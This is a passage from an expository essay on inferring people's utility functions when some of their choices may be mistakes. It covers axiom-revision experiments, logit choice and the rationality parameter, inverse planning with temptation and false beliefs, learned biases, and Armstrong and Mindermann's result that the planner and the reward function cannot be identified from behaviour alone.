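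- *Irrelevant alternatives*: whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B.
- *Dominance*: if one lottery gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, pick that lottery.
- *Transitivity*: preferences should not go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: the axiom that Savage and Allais disputed.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both should not change the choice.
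- *Consistency*: whoever picks A over B once picks it every time.

Six more were *control rules*, each the opposite of an axiom. The control for transitivity, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should pick C over A. There is no good reason to want such a rule, so people who select it are probably confused, eager to please or glad to avoid a decision. Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

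They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers took from earlier studies because people often break the axioms when making these choices. Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. People broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, subjects saw each rule they had selected, along with their choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. Any original or revised answer could determine their payment, so they had a reason to take each stage seriously.

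| | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed choices, as a share of resolved conflicts | Changed choices, as a share of all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard axioms | 468 | 218 | 59 | 79% | 47% |
| Control rules | 124 | 25 | 44 | 36% | 20% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's headline figure is that 79% of revisions favoured the axiom (218 of the 277 conflicts that subjects resolved). Those 218 are 47% of all 468 conflicts. In another 37% of conflicts, subjects changed neither the rule nor their choices.

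Some of the 47% probably doesn't reflect the appeal of the axioms, because people also changed their choices in one out of five conflicts with the control rules, which make no sense. The few people who selected a control rule may have been unusually compliant, but Nielsen and Rehbeck looked separately at subjects who had selected both an axiom and its opposite. These subjects changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the control, so the gap is still more than 20 percentage points.

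The results for dominance make it doubtful that the unresolved conflicts were considered refusals. Ninety percent of subjects selected dominance, more than selected any other rule, yet they left 49% of their violations of it unresolved. It seems unlikely that they wanted to keep both the rule and a choice that was worse by that rule. Some may not have understood the conflict, and others were probably tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

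### Which axioms people return to

The combined figures hide large differences between the axioms.

| | Conflicts with the axiom | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Conflicts with its opposite | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 7 | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 42 | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 22 | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 8 | 25% |
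| Independence | 96 | 34% | 29 | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 16 | 44% |

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data. They weighted each person equally within each axiom, so that people with many violations did not dominate the result, and they accounted for correlation between answers from the same person. People revised towards the axiom significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

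This negative result means little for consistency, because there were only seven conflicts with the control rule. The evidence is much better on independence, the axiom that started the dispute. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested it separately with 500 people online, who changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of 471 conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% of 216 conflicts. So there is no sign that people generally react to conflicts with independence as Savage did.

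Bayle and colleagues consider two explanations. People may reject the independence axiom, or they may find it too complicated to recognise a violation even when shown one. A modeller would need to know which is true. The choices should stay in the data if people reject the axiom, but if people don't understand it, some of the choices may well be mistakes that asking will not reveal.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. On average, people who had selected the axiom and broken it revised 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. Revisions again favoured the axiom, but for about four in five violations, people either left the conflict unresolved or dropped the rule. Online subjects probably paid less attention, since 78% selected the axiom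 and 51% selected its opposite, which means at least 29% selected both. When that many people accept two contradictory rules, selecting a rule is weak evidence of wanting to follow it.

### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, so they never asked people who rejected a rule, broke it and were content with the result. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, had all 237 of their subjects in Bonn review all their choices, whether or not anything conflicted, and showed the choices related to each axiom together. They also left out the control rules, because absurd alternatives might make the axioms look better, and described the axioms as "choice assistants". Subjects selected the experiment's four axioms 61% of the time on average, from 40% for branch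 independence to 83% for dominance.

People might have broken the axioms in these lotteries to avoid regret. In one pair, both options had a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also had a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, so the first is better by the dominance rule. But subjects could see that on 20 of the 100 possible draws, the first option would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads missing out in this way might knowingly choose the second.

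Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fitted either definition, 70% were intentional. Dominance was the only axiom for which mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not selected the axiom at the start, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

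But their classification favors calling violations intentional. If someone doesn't select an axiom, breaks it, and then clicks through the review without changing anything, the violation counts as intentional. It counts as a mistake only if the person changes a choice. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person's view of the axiom was the same at the end as at the beginning. Many of these people may have had firm views, but people who weren't paying attention would have produced the same data.

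The dominance result also depends on the display. In the main experiment, 52% of subjects chose a dominated lottery at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, and none of them chose a dominated one. The detailed display may have given people a reason to choose the dominated lottery or made it harder to notice that the other lottery was better.

### Reflection, deference or a new preference

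A person who revises a choice may have noticed something they had missed. They may also have taken the question as a hint that they had done something wrong, or the question may have given them a preference they did not have before.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, collected evidence on all of these possibilities. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices, with the same options presented in several formats. For example, a student might see a two-stage gamble in one question and the same gamble as a single list of final amounts and their chances in another. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. They mixed in pairs of questions whose answers already matched. The 237 students who came back for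 a second session, two to four weeks later, made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of the matching ones.

So people don't change their answers merely because someone asks about them. They may still change them out of deference, because being told that they contradicted themselves hints at an error in a way that being told they chose the same thing twice does not. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules are a harder test, because people are told of a conflict whether or not the rule is sensible.

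If the students had revised their answers only to satisfy the researchers, they might have settled on different answers in each session. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of initial answers agreed between the sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised answers. This suggests that the revisions came from reflection, but the gain is small and more than a fifth of the revised answers still differed. Some inconsistencies also returned between the sessions, though the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Students broke one rule as often at the end as at the beginning, namely that later investment choices should not depend on an option the person had turned down earlier.

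Benjamin and colleagues also asked students why they had revised their answers. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers treat the second answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. But it could equally mean that the preference was new, in which case the original choice was no mistake when the student made it. (Whether a preference formed in this way should carry more weight than the old one is a philosophical question that the experiment can't answer.)

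Other evidence suggests that some revisions involve little reflection. In their online test of independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave subjects puzzles that measure whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. Subjects with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, while those who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading too much into these correlations, since a quick answer can also reflect a strong preference.

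One participant commented that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed all of them to follow it. This person seems to have used the rule as a tie-breaker. If the options were nearly equal to begin with, the original choice was hardly a mistake, even though the revision is sincere.

For some purposes, it may not matter much why people revise. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that reconsideration reduced the variance of the random error in students' choices by 70%. They found no clear change in the students' average risk aversion, although that estimate is imprecise. A modeller who wants only a group's average risk aversion might therefore get a similar answer from the original choices, if there are enough of them.

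### How to ask fairly

A modeller could tell the canteen customer, who took cake more often when it was in sight, how many cakes they took when they could see them and how many when they couldn't, then ask whether it makes sense to choose differently in the two situations. If the customer says no, the modeller can ask which pattern is closer to what they want. This is fairer than asking, "You eat three times as much cake when you can see it. Would you like to cut down?", which assumes that the visible cake is the problem.

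The customer should also be able to keep both patterns, say they don't know, or say they don't mind which dessert they get. Benjamin and colleagues offered such answers. In a quarter of the cases where students kept conflicting choices, they said some of the options were equally good.

The experiments suggest several other precautions:

- Ask people who reject the rule as well as those who accept it. Otherwise the answers will overstate how many violations are mistakes.
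- Give the arguments on both sides or on neither. If the modeller mentions that visible cake is tempting, they should also mention that people may forget about cake they can't see.
- Make people actively choose to keep their original choices, so that skipping the question doesn't look like a considered answer.
- Include a difference that needs no correction. The modeller could point out that the customer has soup in winter and salad in summer, and ask whether they would like to change that. If many customers offer to, their answers about cake are probably deference too.
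- Keep the list of questions short, because people resolve fewer conflicts as they tire.
- Ask again a few weeks later, and at another time of day. A customer who is about to have lunch may give a different answer from one who has just eaten.

If the customer repeatedly blames temptation, the lunches with cake in view should count for less, and if they say they forget about cake they can't see, the lunches with cake out of view should count for less instead. A customer who wants to keep both patterns has given no reason to discard either, so the utility function should let the value of cake depend on whether it is in sight. If the answer changes with the time of day or the wording of the question, the modeller should remain uncertain about which choices are mistakes instead of picking the most convenient answer.

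## Fitting a utility function when some choices are errors

The simplest methods for fitting a utility function to a person's choices assume that the person has one fixed utility function and departs from it at random. This works well for slips. When mistakes come from temptation or a false belief, the modeller has to describe how they arise and estimate that process together with what the person wants.

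### The ranking that needs the fewest corrections

One way to learn a utility function is to turn each choice into an inequality. If a canteen customer takes fruit when cake is available, then u(fruit) is at least as high as u(cake). With enough inequalities, a program can rule out most utility functions and pick one of the rest. This stops working once the customer takes cake instead of fruit, because only equal scores satisfy both inequalities. In *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student project at Aalborg University, Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) allow one other explanation, that the person's behaviour changed between the two choices.

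*Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) drops the requirement that choices be consistent. It treats contradictory choices as random deviations from a true utility function and presents two algorithms for recovering that function. One learns from all the observations together. The other adapts as new choices come in, which suits people whose preferences change over time. In tests, both algorithms approached the true utility function after very few observations. But such a test requires already knowing the true function, so we can't learn from it whether real people's contradictions are random.

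Economists have a less demanding rule, since it produces only a ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, score each possible ranking by counting, for each choice a person made, how many of the available options it places above the one the person took. They select the ranking with the lowest total. In the canteen data, a ranking with fruit first has a total of 40, one for each cake lunch, and a ranking with cake first has a total of 60, so the rule puts fruit first.

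With two desserts, this is just a majority vote. With more, the rule also takes account of how bad each supposed mistake was. Taking the second-best of five desserts adds one correction, and taking the worst adds four. The rule also uses indirect evidence. Suppose a customer makes 100 choices:

- 48 times they take fruit when the alternative is cake.
- 48 times they take cake when the alternative is yogurt.
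- Twice they take yogurt when the alternative is fruit.
- Twice they take cake when all three are available.

The ranking fruit, cake, yogurt needs only four corrections, and every other ranking needs at least 48. The fewest-corrections rule therefore puts fruit above yogurt, although the customer took yogurt both times they chose between the two. Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which doesn't label any choice a mistake, puts yogurt above fruit because this customer never took fruit when yogurt was available. The fewest-corrections rule overrides the two direct comparisons by assuming transitivity, so it can't show whether breaking transitivity was a mistake.

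Apesteguia and Ballester proved that their rule finds the true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. A wrong ranking must contain two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Switching them removes more corrections than it adds, and repeated switches lead to the true ranking. The condition holds if random noise affects every option's utility in the same way, or if the person picks the wrong option by accident (a "tremble") less than half the time. It can fail when people overlook options. If the customer prefers cake but forgets about it when it isn't on the counter, they choose it at only 40 lunches out of 100, and the rule returns the wrong ranking.

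The total also indicates how much to trust the ranking. Fitting the ranking to the canteen data takes 0.40 corrections per lunch. With two desserts this figure cannot exceed 0.50, so the data support the ranking only weakly.

### Logit choice and the rationality parameter

A ranking doesn't say how much more the customer wants fruit than cake. To estimate that, most modellers use a formula that economists call logit choice and machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality. For two options it is

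P(A) = e^(β·u(A)) / (e^(β·u(A)) + e^(β·u(B)))

where P(A) is the probability that the person picks A. The rationality parameter, β, says how reliably they pick the option with higher utility. At β = 0 they toss a coin. As β grows, they come ever closer to picking the better option every time. In between, they make small mistakes often and large ones rarely.

Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B and taking the logarithm gives

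ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β × (u(A) − u(B))

The modeller can estimate the left-hand side by counting choices. For the pooled canteen data it is ln(60/40) = 0.405, which estimates β times the utility gap. The gap could be 0.405 with β at 1, or 4.05 with β at 0.1, and both predict the same choice probabilities. If one customer chooses fruit 60% of the time and another 80%, the second may want fruit more or may just choose more carefully.

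Often this does no harm. If β stays the same for one person, the modeller can set it to 1, which fixes the unit of utility. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. With a third dessert, the formula also makes a testable prediction. If the customer takes fruit over cake 60% of the time and cake over yogurt 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so the customer should take fruit over yogurt about 69% of the time. If the customer does so 95% of the time, something is wrong with the model.

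Separating β from the utility gap requires outside information. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β in a calibration phase by telling people which utility function to pursue and measuring how well they pursue it. In their simulations, five responses for each of four assigned functions were enough to learn rewards nearly as well as with the true β. The method assumes that people err as much when they pursue their own goals as when they pursue assigned ones, which is doubtful for choices like dessert. Ghosal and colleagues also point out that comparing two options may be much easier than demonstrating the best course of action, so one person may need several values of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each response. Even so, researchers have often left β out, which amounts to setting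 it to 1.

### Slips or a changing appetite

The logit formula follows from adding random noise to each option's utility, as in Chen and Liu's model, if the noise has a Gumbel distribution. The noise could be a lapse of attention or the customer's appetite that day, so the formula doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

The two interpretations fit the lunches equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about whether to remove the cake. With β set to 1 and the utility of cake set to 0, fruit has a utility of 0.405. If the cake lunches were slips, the customer gets an average utility of 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.243 per lunch, and serving only fruit would raise this to 0.405. If appetite varies, the customer picks whichever dessert is better that day. The standard formula then gives an average utility of ln(e^0.405 + e^0) = 0.916 per lunch, while fruit every day still gives 0.405. Removing the cake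 would therefore lower the customer's average utility by 0.511 per lunch. A modeller who calls the random term an "error" has already chosen the first interpretation, and the model's fit is no evidence for that choice.

### Fitting the canteen lunches

The analysis so far treats the 100 lunches as one set, but the customer chose differently when the cake was in sight. Fitting the logit formula separately to the half with the cake in sight and the half with it out of sight gives very different results.

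| Lunches used | Fruit | Cake | β × (utility of fruit − utility of cake) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 | ln(60/40) = 0.405 | Fruit |
| Cake out of sight | 40 | 10 | ln(40/10) = 1.386 | Fruit |
| Cake in sight | 20 | 30 | ln(20/30) = −0.405 | Cake |

A change in β alone can't explain the reversal. If the sight of cake merely made the customer more careless, their choices would move from 80% fruit towards 50%, but not past it to 40%. (Thirty cakes in 50 lunches is weak evidence of a preference for cake, however. Someone with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, about one time in five.)

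Using all the lunches lets the canteen influence the answer, even though it looks like the neutral option. Suppose the customer behaves the same way but the canteen displays cake on 80 days out of 100. They would take fruit at 48 lunches and cake at 52, so cake would rank first. With these percentages, the top choice in the pooled ranking switches from fruit to cake whenever cake is on display more than three-quarters of the time.

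A modeller can avoid this by fitting one gap and one effect of seeing the cake:

β × gap = 1.386 − 1.792 × (1 if the cake is in sight, otherwise 0)

This reproduces both halves of the data exactly. If seeing cake tempts the customer, the modeller removes that effect and reports the first number, so fruit wins. If seeing cake is a useful reminder, the undistorted lunches are the ones with cake in sight, and the gap is 1.386 − 1.792, or about −0.405, so cake wins. If the customer enjoys cake more after seeing it, the whole equation is the utility function and the modeller removes nothing. The equation is the same in all three cases, but the ranking depends on which frame the modeller thinks causes mistakes.

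A modeller who can't decide between temptation and forgetfulness might average the results. If the two seem equally likely, the average gap is 0.490 in favour of fruit. On these assumptions, there is still an even chance that the customer prefers cake, so it would be wrong to report that they probably prefer fruit. The average favours fruit only because the gap is larger in the case where the customer prefers fruit.

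### Estimating a bias together with a preference

In the canteen example, the modeller decides by hand which choices are errors. With richer behaviour, the modeller can sometimes estimate the bias and the preference together, but this requires a specific account of how the bias works. One proposal, which LessWrong attributes to Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, draws on neuroscience and treats habitual choices as deviations from deliberately planned ones. This already assumes that planned choices are a better guide to what people want than habitual ones. Evans and colleagues make the narrower assumption that people may give in to nearby rewards or have false beliefs.

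Their model describes a person walking to lunch by the utility of each restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate k, a rationality parameter, and whether the walker foresees temptation. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A *naive* walker expects to go on valuing things as they do now. A *sophisticated* walker knows that a donut will be harder to resist up close and plans around it. The inference then goes as follows:

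1. List many combinations of these features and give each a starting probability. Evans and colleagues spread the probability evenly within fixed limits.
2. For each combination, work out how such a walker would plan, and use the logit formula to find the probability of each possible move.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the moves that the real walker made. The result says how well that combination explains the walk.
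4. Multiply by the starting probabilities and rescale so that everything adds up to one, as Bayes' rule requires. The total for all the combinations in which the café has higher utility than the donut shop is the probability that the walker prefers the café.

Failing to reach a café can be evidence of wanting to go there. In an invented example, a walker starts seven steps from a café and four steps from a donut shop in another direction. The path to the café forks after four steps, with the café three steps further on and a second, identical donut shop one step away. The walker sets out for the café, turns off at the fork and eats a donut. They walked five steps for a donut they could have had in four, so liking donuts alone doesn't explain the route.

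Suppose the walker is naive, makes no random errors and has a discount rate of 1. At the start, the café is valued at u(café)/8 and the nearer donut shop at u(donut)/5. Since the walker set out for the café, the café must be worth more than 1.6 donuts. At the fork, the donut is one step away and the café three, so their values are u(donut)/2 and u(café)/4. The walker chose the donut, so the café must be worth less than 2 donuts. The walker therefore prefers the café, but not by much.

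If the discount rate k is unknown, each possible value allows a different range for the café's worth. At k = 0.5, the café is worth between 1.5 and 1.67 donuts, and at k = 3, between 1.69 and 2.5. At k = 0.2 or below, no utilities explain the walk. The route is therefore evidence about both the walker's tastes and the strength of the temptation. But this assumes the walker knew about the nearer donut shop. If they didn't, they may have taken what they thought was the shortest route to a donut, and the café may be worth nothing to them, so Evans and colleagues estimate the walker's beliefs at the same time.

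If someone walks to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, the walk is evidence of a high utility for noodles only to the extent that the walker believed the shop was open.

### Checking the inferences against human judges

Evans and colleagues compared their model with people who saw the same walks, because there were no real walkers whose preferences they could check. In one experiment, 31 people explained a walk that ended at a donut shop on the way to the café, and 40 explained a detour that avoided the donut shop. None knew anything about the walker's past. The researchers sorted the explanations into four types and used the model to calculate how well each type accounted for the walk. The three best explanations were the same for people and the model in both cases.

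Both the participants and the model gave temptation less weight than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better than the first. Temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the example above, which lowers its probability under Bayes' rule. It ranked first only among participants who had already seen the walker go to the café, so an observer needs some history to interpret a single choice as a lapse.

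This agreement is evidence that the model's conclusions resemble an onlooker's, but not that either set of conclusions is right, since the walkers were fictional and had no preferences to discover. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The numbers also depend on the starting assumptions. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café after three walks, but that figure would be higher if the modeller assumed from the start that people seldom act at random.

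### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. Their simplest case is a choice between an option worth nothing and one worth 1, 2, 3 or more. A rational person always takes the valuable option, so an observer can't learn from their choices how valuable it is. Someone who follows the logit formula with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. After enough choices, an observer can tell these values apart. This works only if the observer knows β, because someone with β = 2 and an option worth 1 would also take it 88% of the time.

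Systematic bias has the same effect. If the walker in the earlier example had gone straight to the café, we would know only that they liked it enough to make the trip. Because they gave in on the way, we also know an upper limit on how much they like it.

Chan and colleagues tested this more widely by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality. They began with the standard method for planning several steps ahead, in which the value of a situation is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of what comes next, averaged over the possible outcomes. They then changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the best action with a logit choice produced random error, and distorting the probabilities produced optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Other changes produced short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, loss aversion, and a tendency to care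 only about the most intense moment of an experience.

The researchers created 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each. An observer who knew the exact type and strength of the irrationality watched the simulated person act, and the researchers measured how much probability the observer then assigned to the true reward function. With 30 observed actions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, all except the one based on loss aversion, led to a higher probability than perfect rationality did at some strength. This comparison is biased towards irrationality because it uses the best strength for each kind, and many of the extreme settings gave worse results than rational behaviour.

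In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four weights a driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the weight was, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if the weight was high enough, and watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

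These results count against deleting choices that look like mistakes. A mistake can be some of the best evidence in the data if the modeller knows how it came about. But the modeller can't directly observe the type and strength of real people's biases, and Chan and colleagues also found that inference with the wrong error model can be worse than no inference at all.

### Learning the biases from data

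A modeller who doesn't know which biases people have might try to learn those too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the appeal with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

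Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person gets from a utility function to a plan, whatever biases that involves. They could then run the inference backwards, adjusting the utilities until the network produced the plans they had observed. This can't work without further assumptions. A person who skilfully pursues what they want behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always does the worst possible thing. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two ways of supplying the rest:

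- In the first method, the modeller already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the biases from 7,000 of these and then infers the utilities in 1,000 others.
- In the second, the modeller knows none of the utilities but assumes that the person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusts its picture of the person's planning and utilities together.

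They tested both learning methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes with seven rewards or penalties. Half of these people made random errors, and most had a systematic bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred utilities, as a percentage of the maximum. A network that assumed perfect rationality scored 67% on average, and one that assumed logit choice scored 80%. The first learning method scored 89.5% and the second about 85–86%. Without the initial training on a perfect planner, the second method scored close to zero.

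Learning the biases therefore helped, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning calculation scored 98% and the learning methods about 87% and 86%. Their detailed results are more mixed. The table compares the exact calculation, which assumes the person always plans perfectly, with the first learning method.

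| Simulated people | Exact calculation, assumes no mistakes | Network that learned the biases |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 98% | 87% |
| Systematic bias only (average of five kinds) | 95% | 87% |
| Random error, with or without bias (average of six kinds) | 48% | 92% |

The exact calculation did well with biased people because most of them still ended up at the best spot in the maze, which was usually all the observer needed to know. It did badly with random error because it made no allowance for it. A version that did would presumably have done much better, so the results don't settle whether learning biases is worthwhile. The data requirements are a problem either way, since each of the 8,000 observations was a complete plan for what the person would do from any position in the maze, far more information than the one dessert a canteen customer chooses each day.

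### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer research has extended the approach of Evans, Shah, Chan and their colleagues (2016–2021) to mistakes they left out. One of these is inattention, which may be why the customer didn't ask for cake they couldn't see. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver keeps an object in the picture if noticing it improves the plan enough to justify the effort, but may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may not look out for ice. The researchers take the driver's goals as given and estimate these habits from the route.

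Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, with 125 drives each. Their estimates were more accurate for a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which matter little if hit, than for a habit of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that most drivers notice the car whatever their habits, and a habit that rarely affects behaviour is hard to detect. If attention to desserts worked the same way, people would seldom forget an option that mattered a lot to them, so forgetting the cake would be weak evidence that the customer doesn't want it very much. The researchers also applied the method to traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were still simulated.

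*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine-learning name for inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that the person already knows how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead considers people who are still finding out what works. If we know only that someone's choices improve until they do about as well as possible, we can in general learn only which action they like best in each situation. If their choices also follow something like the logit formula along the way, we can bound the error in the whole reward function, and the bounds depend on how often the person visited each situation. As in Chan and colleagues' example, people have to choose the inferior options sometimes for us to learn how inferior those options are.

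Other recent work distinguishes more carefully between what people want and how they think they can get it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects economists' models with those from machine learning and covers models in which gathering information has a cost, so that a person may sensibly choose without knowing everything. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models playing games with a partner. The utility function scores outcomes, and a separate calculation scores each move by what the partner is likely to do next. A player who values cooperation highly may therefore still refuse to cooperate because it expects to be cheated.

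Each of these methods adds something that must be inferred from the data, such as a habit of attention or a belief about a partner. More observations will not always make this possible. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biased people act exactly like unbiased people in different circumstances, however long anyone watches them.

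## What choices cannot reveal, and what a wrong error model costs

A modeller who tries to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong can run into two problems. One is a lack of *identifiability*, which means that several utility functions, each with its own account of the person's mistakes, explain the same choices equally well. The other is *misspecification*, which means that the error model differs from how the person really chooses. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect neither problem to disappear completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

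### Every utility function fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The reward function says how much the person wants each outcome. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so p(R) is what the person does in every situation. All of the person's skill, biases and blunders belong to the planner. An observer tries to work out R from the person's behaviour. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows p(R) in full.

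Imagine a canteen customer who always takes fruit when the cake is out of sight and always takes cake when it is in sight. Call this behaviour π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof chooses p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. If the customer's wants have no effect on what they do, they might love cake, hate it or care only about soup, and still behave this way.

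Nobody would believe in such a planner, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out, so the grounds for rejecting it have to come from something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

They also construct three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour. An *indifferent* planner ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere. A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the greedy reward function with its sign reversed. The table applies these three explanations, and the temptation and forgetting stories, to the canteen.

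| Explanation | Cake out of sight: fruit, cake | Cake in sight: fruit, cake | Which lunches are mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | All |
| Wants fruit, gives in to visible cake | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Those with cake in sight |
| Wants cake, forgets it when it is out of sight | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Those with cake out of sight |

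Some ambiguity about utility is harmless, such as the choice of unit. Other ambiguity goes away when the observer sees the person in new situations. If someone always takes cake over fruit, we can find out how cake compares with ice cream by offering both. The ambiguity between planners can remain however many new situations we observe, because each degenerate explanation extends to all of them. For example, if we add ice cream to the lunch options, whatever the indifferent customer picks can be explained as another habit.

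### How badly an observer could go wrong

*Regret* is how much worse a decision turns out for a person than the best available decision would have. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a helper who knows nothing about the reward function follows some plan h. Then

max over R of Regret(h, R) ≥ ½ × max over h′ and R of Regret(h′, R)

Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the helper picks a customer's dessert, and utilities lie between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to serve a dessert worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If the desserts have those values, a helper who tosses a coin has an average regret of 1, whichever dessert the customer prefers. Favouring either dessert risks a higher average regret, because the customer may prefer the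 other. Without assumptions about the customer's planner, watching the customer gives the helper no better guarantee than tossing the coin.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for records of a person's past. Suppose two possible people would leave exactly the same kind of record but want different things. A procedure that reads only the record will give any particular answer as often for one person as for the other. Its chances of being right about each person therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the record. The result holds only while the data from the two people are indistinguishable, so it is not an argument against collecting other kinds of evidence.

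### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Any explanation (p, R) contains a full description of the behaviour, because the short instruction "apply p to R" produces π. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
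2. A few short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate explanations. For the greedy one, they are "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else" and "take the highest". So the degenerate explanations are among the shortest.
3. An explanation that people would find reasonable is longer than these.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, translating from one to the other adds at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could even invent a language in which the right explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, where operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short, though how short is a matter of intuition. Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

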